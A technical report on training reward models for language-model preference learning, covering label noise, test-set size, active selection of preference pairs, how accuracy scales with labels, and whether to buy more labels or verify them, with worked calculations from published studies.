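Results depend heavily on the starting model. *RewardUQ* ranked methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. Heads on a general language model did worse than LoRA ensembles, but they improved considerably on a model already tuned for reward prediction with about 26 million preference pairs. A team that starts from the tuned model may see little change from another 5,000 labels, and needs to make sure its test pairs weren't among the 26 million.

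Duan, Liu and colleagues (*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, 2025) trained a multi-head model to check each step of a maths solution and used disagreement among the heads to choose which solutions to label. Performance rose with the number of heads and levelled off at about 32.

### Mistakes in the test labels

Let $a$ be the share of test pairs on which the ensemble picks the better output, and $q$ the share on which the test label does. The two match when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the measured accuracy is

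$$m=aq+(1-a)(1-q).$$

When single-annotator labels are right 84% of the time, an improvement in true accuracy from 85% to 90% is measured as a rise from 73.8% to 77.2%, and a perfect ensemble would score 84%. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $2q-1$, where $q$ is the accuracy of the labels. Here that factor is 0.68, so the measured gain is about a third smaller than the true one.

A team that knows $q$ can work backwards:

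$$a=\frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

The implied true accuracy is sensitive to $q$. A measured accuracy of 77.2% implies a true accuracy of 90% if 84% of the test labels are right, but 95% if 80% are right. The obvious way to estimate $q$ is to have experts recheck a random sample of the test labels.

The formula fails if the ensemble has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators prefer a long, wrong answer on 10% of pairs and are right on the rest. An ensemble that learns this habit perfectly has a measured accuracy of 100% against the annotators' labels and a true accuracy of 90%. Another ensemble, trained on fact-checked labels, gets every pair right but has a measured accuracy of 90%. The team would conclude that fact-checking had lowered accuracy by ten points. The team therefore needs a verified test set most when it is improving its training labels.

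### How many test pairs

Even with perfect labels, accuracy measured on a test set has sampling error. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 1,000 pairs and 75% accuracy, this is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 2.7 points. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so a team with such data should calculate the margin by resampling whole prompts.

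Testing two ensembles on the same pairs measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than using separate test sets, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose only one ensemble is right on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the new one on 65 of these and the old one on 35. The new ensemble is then 3 points more accurate, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.10/1000}$, or 1 point. With separate test sets of 1,000 pairs each, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. The team needs 4,000 shared pairs to reduce the standard error from 1 point to half a point.

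Mistakes in the test labels shrink the measured difference between the two ensembles to 0.68 times its true value. The standard error stays about the same, because whenever the ensembles choose different outputs, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. To compensate, the team needs $1/0.68^2$, or about 2.2, times as many pairs.

Needing fewer test pairs doesn't by itself justify verifying their labels, because verification takes more labels in total. Matching 1,000 perfectly labelled pairs takes about 2,160 single-annotator labels. With two annotators and an expert for disputes (96% right, 2.27 labels per pair), it takes only 1,180 pairs, but about 2,680 labels. The better reason to verify is that extra pairs don't remove mistakes that the annotators and the ensemble share.

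Training seeds are another source of error. Melikidze and colleagues trained a single reward model on the same data with five different seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a reward model to find the best of four answers. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They treat differences of at least 2 points as significant, but two runs that differ only in their seeds would be more than 2 points apart about a fifth of the time. Averaging five seeds for each condition reduces the standard error of a difference to 0.7 points. An ensemble's accuracy should vary less than a single model's because it averages over its members, but the team still needs to train more than one ensemble to check this.

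### Rules for choosing pairs

So far the team has labelled pairs at random. With a large pool of unlabelled pairs, it can instead use the current ensemble to guess which labels would be most informative, which is called active learning. The simplest rule is to label the pairs on which the ensemble is least confident, meaning those with predicted probabilities nearest to 0.5. Another is to label the pairs on which the members' probabilities differ most. A team that already has some labels can also look for pairs similar to those its model got wrong, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did for Skywork-Reward-V2.

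Other rules come from optimal design, a branch of statistics about which measurements to take. G-optimal design chooses labels to reduce the greatest uncertainty about any pair's score difference, and D-optimal design chooses them to reduce the overall uncertainty about the model's weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that neither accounts for whether the winner is already clear. For each pair, they take half the width of the plausible range for the score difference and subtract the size of the estimated difference. If the result is positive, the range includes zero and either output could be better. They choose the pair with the largest result to label.

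| Pair | Estimated score difference | Plausible range | Same range as probabilities | Half-width minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.73 to 0.99 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.48 to 0.57 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.38 to 0.92 | 0.5 |

The least-confident rule chooses pair B, although there is already good evidence that B is nearly a tie. A rule based on the widest range of scores chooses A, although the same output wins throughout that range. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses C. A rule based on disagreement in probabilities would probably choose C too, because the sigmoid shrinks differences between scores far from zero.

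Zhao and Jun also prove that the choice of what to label can greatly change the number of labels needed. Their example has $d$ separate kinds of pair. All but one have a score difference of 1, and the last has a small difference $\epsilon$. A G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly, so every kind gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows like $d/\epsilon^2$. With their rule, the total grows like $d+1/\epsilon^2$. If $d$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the totals are 10,000 labels for the G-optimal method and 200 for their rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

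They built the example to show this contrast, and they aim to pick the right winner on every pair, however close. A team may not care much about pair B, because if readers prefer one answer 52% of the time, choosing the other does little harm. Verifying the label would also be expensive, because careful annotators often disagree on such pairs.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible score at random for each output and picks the output with the highest draw. Double Thompson sampling repeats the draw until it picks a second output to compare with the first. This method favours outputs that are, or might be, good, so it suits a team that wants to find the best answers. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), which used human feedback to improve language models, reported its best results with double Thompson sampling.

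### Does selection beat random labelling?

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a single reward model with a linear head on a frozen language model, added 50 labels at a time, and averaged 50 runs. Their rule gave higher accuracy than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while least-confident selection started slowly and nearly matched their rule by the end. They scored accuracy against the dataset's labels, so label mistakes probably reduced the measured differences between rules.

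They also had the trained models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule again did better than the others, but some confidence intervals included zero. In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, least-confident selection did much worse than every other method. It mostly chose the hard pairs, which resembled one another, and many of the easy ones remained uncertain.

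Melikidze and colleagues ran a larger comparison. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, and an ensemble of 20 heads scored all of them. A selection rule then picked two responses, and a large language model labelled the pair. Nobody verified these labels. After about 60,000 prompts, the researchers trained a separate, single reward model on the selected pairs. The ensemble therefore affected the results only through the choice of pairs.

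| Selection rule | Average judge score of preferred and rejected responses (1–5) | Gain on RewardBench 2, UltraFeedback prompts | Gain on RewardBench 2, Skywork prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 and 3.6 | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 3.7 and 3.2 | 29.7 | 24.4 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 and 4.6 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| Highest random draw against lowest | 4.8 and 2.0 | 31.2 | 25.6 |
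| Largest plausible quality gap | 4.7 and 2.1 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| Judge scores all 30, best against worst | 4.9 and 1.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 |

The gains are in points above an untrained base score of 29.0. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers think this is because it kept comparing two strong responses, which gives the reward model little to learn from. This result needn't contradict the success of *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, since a method can find excellent answers without training a reward model that recognises bad ones.

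Melikidze and colleagues recommend the two rules in the table that use only the ensemble's scores to look for a quality gap. The evidence that these rules help train reward models is weaker than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated them with five seeds on the UltraFeedback prompts, the average gains were 27.7 points for the random-draw version and 28.2 for the largest plausible gap, almost the same as the 27.8 for random selection. The repeats may have used different settings, because the original gain of 33.9 is about five of the repeats' standard deviations above their mean.

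The researchers also tried 12 combinations of settings for the active rules and chose the best one for reward modelling by its score on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they report. Random selection had no settings to tune. If all 12 combinations were equally good and each ran once, the best would still beat the average by about 1.6 standard deviations through luck, or about 4 points for the random-draw version and 2 for the largest plausible gap. This could explain the random-draw version's entire lead over random selection, but not the 6.1-point lead of the largest plausible gap.

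The saving in labels was also modest for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset, or about a third fewer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the data, but only for fine-tuning language models directly on the pairs. On the Skywork prompts, the dataset's original, curated pairs produced a gain of 37.7 points, more than any of the selection rules.

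Duan and colleagues found a clearer benefit, though their labels were for steps in maths solutions rather than preference pairs. They selected solutions for labelling if the model's heads disagreed about a step or if the heads' average prediction was uncertain, and another AI model supplied the labels. With half the labels, this method matched the result from the full set of 100,000 and beat random selection by 3.3%. They highlighted this result from a search over 12 combinations of thresholds, but most of the others also beat random selection. Using both kinds of uncertainty worked better than using either alone. Gleave and Irving, by contrast, found no gain over random selection when they used ensemble disagreement to choose preference pairs.

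### Very large savings

Asghari and colleagues report a much larger reduction in labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system trained a language model that did as well as one from a conventional process with 200,000. For each prompt, the system samples 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and chooses the pair on which the predicted probabilities of its 100 heads vary most. In one example, where the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the probabilities vary least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

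Selection accounts for only part of that tenfold reduction in labels. The conventional process collected all its responses from the original language model, whereas the new one kept updating the language model and collecting responses from the latest version. The researchers measured how often the final language model's answers beat the original's, not the reward model's pairwise accuracy. Both the training labels and the final verdicts came from a larger reward model that stood in for human annotators. The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction, with a million labels matching the results of a billion, by extrapolating the conventional process's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

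*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), from Google Ads, reports another large reduction in training data, this time with human experts. A language model first sorts ads into acceptable ones and ones that violate a policy, such as clickbait. The system groups similar ads within each category, looks for groups that overlap, and sends experts neighbouring ads that have different labels. The experts' labels train the next version of the model, and the process repeats. The models are single classifiers, not reward models.

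Krause and Chang compared a few hundred expert labels with about 100,000 from crowdworkers. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Model size | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
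| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model gained almost nothing, so good labels alone weren't enough. For the larger model, the experiment can't separate the effect of expert labels from the effect of selection, because both were introduced at once. The share of policy violations in the data also rose, from about 5% to about 40%. The evaluation sets were small too. With about 150 ads for the harder task, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.15, which is as large as the gain. The gain on the simpler task is harder to attribute to chance.

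### How selection distorts a learning curve

A learning curve from actively selected labels mixes the effect of having more labels with the effect of choosing them well. Suppose the team has exactly 40,000 unlabelled pairs. Whatever order it labels them in, it finishes with the same training set, so an ensemble that starts again from the same weights should finish with about the same accuracy. The numbers might look like this:

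| Labels | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 76% | 78% |
| 40,000 | 79% | 79% |

The last doubling of the labels adds three points under random selection but only one under active selection, which has already used up the informative pairs in this pool. A new batch of pairs might still add three points, so a team that saw only the active selection curve might stop buying labels too soon.

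Test results can be misleading in a similar way if the test set comes from the selected pairs, as it did in Krause and Chang's experiment. Suppose an ensemble is right on 95% of the easy pairs, which make up 80% of ordinary use, and on 60% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 88%. If new labels raise its accuracy on hard pairs to 70%, its overall accuracy rises by only two points, but a test set of only hard pairs shows a gain of ten.

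Selected pairs are also harder to label. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of random pairs but only 58% of selected ones. If their mistakes are independent, each annotator is right on 84% of random pairs and 70% of selected ones. Later rounds of active selection would then contain more mistakes as well as more labels. If the team verifies labels by keeping only the pairs on which both annotators agree, it pays for two labels on every selected pair and discards 42% of those pairs. Of the labels it keeps, 16% are still wrong for selected pairs, compared with 4% for random ones.

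The team can run two series side by side to separate the effect of selecting pairs from the effect of adding labels. Both start with the same 5,000 labeled pairs, drawn at random. In each later round, half of the new labels go to random pairs for the first series, and half go to pairs for the second series, chosen by an ensemble trained only on that series. After the team has bought 40,000 labels, each series contains 22,500, including the shared 5,000. The first series gives a learning curve unaffected by selection, and the gap between the two series at equal size measures the benefit of selection. The team should test both on the same verified, randomly drawn pairs.

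## How accuracy changes as labels are added

Accuracy on randomly drawn pairs tends to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of labels doubles. In early experiments, the gain was about one percentage point per doubling. Later experiments showed larger gains on some datasets, but often no gain on tests that don't resemble the training data. All the experiments in this section trained single reward models, not ensembles. They varied the number of labels and sometimes the labels' source, and few used individually verified labels.

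### The early curves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as a single person.

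A constant gain per doubling means that each extra label adds less accuracy than the one before. At 1.1 points per doubling, adding 8,000 labels raises accuracy by 1.1 points for a team that already has 8,000, but by only about 0.2 points for a team that has 64,000. A test set of 1,000 pairs is far too small to detect a gain of 0.2 points.

Mistakes in the validation labels probably make the measured gain smaller than the true one. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. By the earlier calculation, which is only rough for summaries, labels with that level of agreement are right 84% of the time, and their errors would reduce a true gain of about 1.6 points to the measured 1.1.

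Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar pattern in conversations with Anthropic's models. For comparisons of helpfulness, they fitted accuracy with

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. They don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, and if it is base 10, about half a point. In either case, doubling the data is worth about twice as much as doubling the model size, whereas in OpenAI's experiments model size was worth more. The two teams used different tasks and models, so there is little reason to expect one exchange rate between data and size.

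The formula also describes only part of Bai and colleagues' data. The curves were less regular when they mixed helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness comparisons. When they trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, the curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. Their labels were also noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

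Accuracy can keep rising well beyond these dataset sizes. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, in which reward model accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples, 5.5 doublings beyond 64,000. The gains must eventually shrink, if only because mistakes in the test labels limit measured accuracy.

### Four datasets and an outside benchmark

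Shen and colleagues ran the same experiment on four public datasets, which makes their slopes easier to compare. The datasets were Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from LMSYS's chatbot comparison site, and PKU-SafeRLHF. They used models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Accuracy rose fastest on SafeRLHF. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy on that dataset's held-out pairs by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. On every dataset, the models with 7 billion parameters gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones. A team that starts from a much stronger model might therefore gain even less, although the experiments can't establish this.

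The researchers also calculated how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model. This measure makes small samples look better than they are, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If the full dataset gives 70% accuracy, the threshold is 66.5%, which is only 83% of the full dataset's improvement over guessing.

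One possible reason for the early plateau is that HH-RLHF contains many pairs of similar outputs, from which a model might learn little. To test this, Shen and colleagues trained models on only the dissimilar pairs and compared them with models trained on equally large random samples. The smallest model often did better with dissimilar pairs, but the choice made little difference for the larger ones. So similarity, as they measured it, probably doesn't explain much of the plateau.

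On RewardBench, which tests chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety, more training data didn't raise the score for most datasets and categories, and sometimes lowered it. The source of the data mattered more than the amount. UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores at every sample size, HH-RLHF the best reasoning scores, and SafeRLHF the best safety scores. In one comparison, probably in the safety category, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

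### Why the two kinds of curve diverge

A reward model trained on labels from one source learns to recognise qualities that make an output better almost anywhere, such as answering the question. It also learns patterns specific to that source, including the annotators' tastes and the typical faults of the language models that wrote the outputs. Both kinds of learning raise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, but the second may be useless or harmful on pairs from other sources.

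Suppose the better output is the longer one in 65% of a team's pairs, but in only 40% of a benchmark's pairs. As the team adds labels, its reward model relies more on length:

| Labels | Accuracy when the better output is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Accuracy on the team's pairs | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75% | 60% | 69.8% | 66.0% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 50% | 72.8% | 64.0% |

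The same change in the model raises one curve by three points and lowers the other by two. If the team tested only on its own pairs, it would see only the rise.

Real reward models rely partly on length. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

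A model can also do badly on a benchmark because its training labels never covered the skill being tested. Labelling another 50,000 casual chats probably won't make a model much better at spotting errors in a proof. But it is hard to predict how far a skill will transfer. The same summary model was trained only on Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons of news summaries, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

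Even within one subject, the labels should cover many prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to recognise correct maths solutions, using 11,000 questions. They increased the data by adding either questions or solutions to the same questions. For example, they could get 55,000 labelled solutions from five attempts at each of the 11,000 questions or from 40 attempts at each of 1,375. For a given number of solutions, reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at choosing the best of 4 or 64 new solutions, and the advantage was larger with 64. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not hold for matters of taste. Still, a team collecting 10,000 labels should probably prefer one pair from each of 10,000 prompts to ten pairs from each of 1,000.

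### Which preferences improve with scale

The largest public experiment of this kind, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used unverified votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The researchers collected about 15 million pairs of answers and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters and tested them on three kinds of preference.

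The clearest improvement was in detecting outputs that look good but aren't. The tests included answers with inserted factual errors and polished answers that were off topic or incomplete. Loss on all three test sets fell steadily as the training data grew, for every model size. The researchers conclude that reward models may miss such outputs because they are trained on too little data.

Bai and colleagues had seen the same weakness with far fewer comparisons. Their largest model made three confident mistakes on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In all three, it scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

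On questions with right answers, such as maths, coding and science, the benefit of more data depended on model size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six test sets. The middle one improved slightly on two, and its loss rose on some of the harder ones. Only the largest improved on all six. Shen and colleagues found the opposite pattern on held-out pairs, where larger models gained less. Both results can be true if a large model quickly learns what one group of annotators likes, but judging difficult answers takes both a capable model and a lot of data.

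Wang, Lin and colleagues used three sets of subjective preference labels, which came from Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4. With more data, loss on these sets soon stopped falling, and on some it rose.

These curves show loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. A model that is right on 80% of pairs has an average loss of 0.50 if it gives its choices a probability of 0.8, but 0.62 if doubling its scores raises that probability to 0.94. The models may therefore have kept getting better at picking the preferred output even where the curves are flat or rising.

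The researchers attribute this to style. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and AI systems that supplied the test labels seem to favour long, heavily formatted answers. When the researchers adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the mid-sized one on two of the three test sets. But the adjusted results still didn't improve with more data, which they call an open question.

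Their analysis of length also shows that the shift in the worked example above can go the other way. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and on 57% of those in which it was shorter. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model seems to have learned to favor longer answers first and learned the exceptions later. A team with only a few thousand labels may stop training while its model still relies on length.

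The choice of forum made a large difference. With 800,000 pairs from each, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.4% on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3%, so narrowing the subject lowered the score surprisingly little. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' result, because a single mathematics site still contains many different questions.

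### When a few thousand labels follow millions of votes

Few teams would use forum votes as their only labels, so Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the model further on three ordinary preference datasets and compared the results with those from a model not trained on the votes. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, adjusted for style, first without the votes and then with them.

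| Test | About 7,000 labels (HelpSteer2) | About 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | About 800,000 (RLHFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, Chatbot Arena | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Polished but wrong answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The votes helped most when the team had few other labels. On code, they added 8.6 points with 7,000 labels but only 1.3 with 800,000. A team with 5,000 to 40,000 verified labels is closer to the smaller figure, so starting from a model trained on votes could improve accuracy more than doubling its labels. It would also change the learning curve, because a model already trained on millions of votes has less to learn from the next 5,000 labels.

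The columns also differ in source, so they aren't points on one learning curve, but they show that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. The model trained on 800,000 pairs was the best of the three on code and the worst on harmlessness, by about nine points. On polished but wrong answers, the model that had seen the votes did best after training on the smallest dataset. The researchers suggest that further training disrupts some of what the model learned from the votes.

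### How much a language model can gain from the labels

Accuracy is only an indirect guide to how much a reward model can improve a language model's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising lightly against their reward model improved summaries. When they optimised harder, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less. The language model had moved towards outputs that the reward model scored inaccurately.

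Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the best achievable improvement depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They limit how far the improved language model can move from the original, using a measure called KL divergence, and call this limit the divergence budget, $K$. If the language model writes $N$ drafts and the reward model picks one, the divergence is conventionally $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 8.0 for 8,192. Their result is that

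$$\text{achievable gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The gain from labels is like the gain from picking the best of many random draws. If output quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. For large numbers of draws, this distance grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs and, in the simplified model, give no information about any others, so even perfect use of the labels can do no better than picking the best of those $2M$. The divergence budget sets a similar limit, since a budget of $K$ allows roughly a choice among $e^K$ outputs, and the lower of the two limits determines the gain.

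Suppose the labels are the limit and the team goes from 10,000 to 100,000. The gain grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 100{,}000}{\log 10{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{5}{4}}\approx 1.12,$$

so ten times the labels buy about 12% more improvement. The full theorem replaces $\log M$ with approximately $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, a rough stand-in for how well labels generalise. If $p$ is 0.01, the same calculation gives 22%. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the 12% is only a rough guide.

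To benefit fully from the extra labels, the team also has to choose among more drafts. In the simplified model, ten times as many labels can support a choice among up to ten times as many drafts. If the team keeps choosing among 16, a more accurate reward model should still choose better, but there is reason to expect less than 12%. $K$ is then only 1.8, far below $\log 10{,}000=9.2$, and at that level the formula, which ignores constant factors, shows no gain from more labels.

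To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, which labelled up to 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each small model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored its choices. The researchers varied the number of answers each small model chose from and recorded its best average gold score. A team using human labels wouldn't know in advance which number of answers would give the best score.

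For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference between the two logarithmic forms was not statistically significant. When the researchers added realistic noise to the labels, plain $\log M$ fitted this model's gain slightly better.

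The $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ forms are hard to tell apart over this range. If both curves have the same gain at 600 comparisons and the same gain at 300,000, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between those points. The larger models gave some evidence for the square root, at least with noiseless labels. The choice begins to matter only in long extrapolations, so a team deciding whether to double its labels can use either form. At 30 million comparisons, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve has risen by a further 59% of the original rise, and the $\log M$ curve by 74%.

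The experiment measures gold reward, not pairwise accuracy, so a 12% larger gain doesn't mean 12% higher accuracy. A reward model could rank mediocre answers much more accurately and still give the same answer out of 8,192 the highest score. The labels were also simulated, so the gold model's biases counted as correct and its labeling criteria never changed. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and the curve shows the combined effect of more labels and more varied prompts.

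### Averaging members or adding labels

An ensemble can raise accuracy without new labels, because averaging the members' scores cancels some of their individual mistakes. No published experiment seems to compare this gain with the gain from more data. Aouad and colleagues mention ensembles only as a known way to limit the damage from optimising too hard.

As a rough model, suppose the true difference in score between two outputs is 1. Each member's estimate of this difference includes an error shared by all members, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent error of its own. Both errors are normally distributed. The ensemble picks the better output whenever the average of its members' estimates is above zero.

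| Standard deviation of individual errors | One member | Four members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 83.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

In the first row, using four members raises accuracy by two points, about as much as doubling the data twice did in OpenAI's summary experiment. In the second row, where the members are more alike, it raises accuracy by less than half a point. Heads on a frozen model are probably closer to the second row than separately pretrained members are. In both rows, even an unlimited number of members would still make the errors they share.

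New labels can reduce the errors that ensemble members share. In the first row, a single member would match the four-member ensemble if more labels cut the standard deviation of the shared error from 1 to 0.9. New labels have this effect only if they correct mistakes the members share. If every annotator prefers confident answers, another 10,000 labels from the same annotators will not reduce the error this preference causes.

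More labels probably shrink individual errors too, since the random seed should matter less when the data determine more of the answer. Averaging would then help most in the rounds with the fewest labels. For example, over three doublings, single members might go from 70% to 79%, a gain of 3 points per doubling, while the ensemble goes from 73% to 80%, a gain of about 2.3. A team could therefore overestimate its ensemble's progress if it bases the prediction on a published single-model slope.

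The team can use its own retraining rounds to work out how many labels averaging is worth. If the ensemble reaches 76% accuracy with 10,000 labels and its members need 20,000 to reach 76% on average, then averaging at 10,000 labels improves accuracy as much as adding another 10,000 would. The team buys labels only once, but most kinds of ensemble need extra scoring passes each time they score an output.

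## Better labels against more labels

A team that can pay for 20,000 more judgements can label 20,000 new pairs once each, or label fewer pairs and check the labels. If annotators' mistakes are random, a reward model usually learns more from the larger set of single labels. Checking is better when the mistakes follow a pattern, when good pairs are scarce, or when the team will use the labels for testing. All the experiments below trained single models, not ensembles.

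### How much a noisy label is worth

Let $d$ be the true score difference between outputs A and B, and $p=\sigma(d)$ the probability that a clean label favours A. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown number such as $d$. For a binary outcome, it is the squared slope of $p$ with respect to $d$, divided by the outcome's variance, $p(1-p)$. The slope of the sigmoid is also $p(1-p)$, so one clean label provides Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about $d$.

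Now suppose a share $e$ of labels point to the wrong output at random. The label favours A with probability $q=e+(1-2e)p$. The noise multiplies the slope by $1-2e$, which enters squared, and it moves the probability towards one half, which raises the variance. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{information in a noisy label}}{\text{information in a clean label}}=(1-2e)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}\;\le\;(1-2e)^2.$$

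The two sides are equal when the outputs are evenly matched. In that case, a label from a single annotator who is wrong 16% of the time provides 0.68², or 46%, of the information in a clean label. A label on which two such annotators agree is wrong 3.5% of the time and provides 86%. A label that is wrong 50% of the time provides no information.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) finds the same exchange rate between label quality and quantity for language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It proves an upper bound on the error that is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the noise rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the bound constant therefore takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would without noise, or 2.2 times as many at a noise rate of 16%.

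### Spending 20,000 judgements

The table applies the formula to the checking procedures described earlier, for evenly matched pairs. It gives an expert's judgement the same cost as anyone else's, which favours the last row.

| Procedure | Pairs in the training set | Noise rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 20,000 | 16% | 9,200 |
| Two annotators, drop disagreements | 7,300 | 3.5% | 6,300 |
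| Majority of three | 6,700 | 6.9% | 5,000 |
| Two annotators, a third only if they disagree | 8,800 | 6.9% | 6,600 |
| Two annotators, an expert only if they disagree | 8,800 | 3.9% | 7,500 |

Labelling each pair once gives clearly more information per judgement than labelling it twice and dropping disagreements. Dropping disagreements takes about 2.7 judgements for each label kept, and that label carries only 1.9 times the information of an unchecked one. This ranking doesn't depend on how accurate the annotators are. If each annotator has error rate $e$ and two annotators agree on a share $k$ of pairs, the information per judgement is $(1-2e)^2$ for single labels and $(1-2e)^2/(2k)$ when the team drops disagreements. Since $k$ is never below one half, the second value is never higher than the first.

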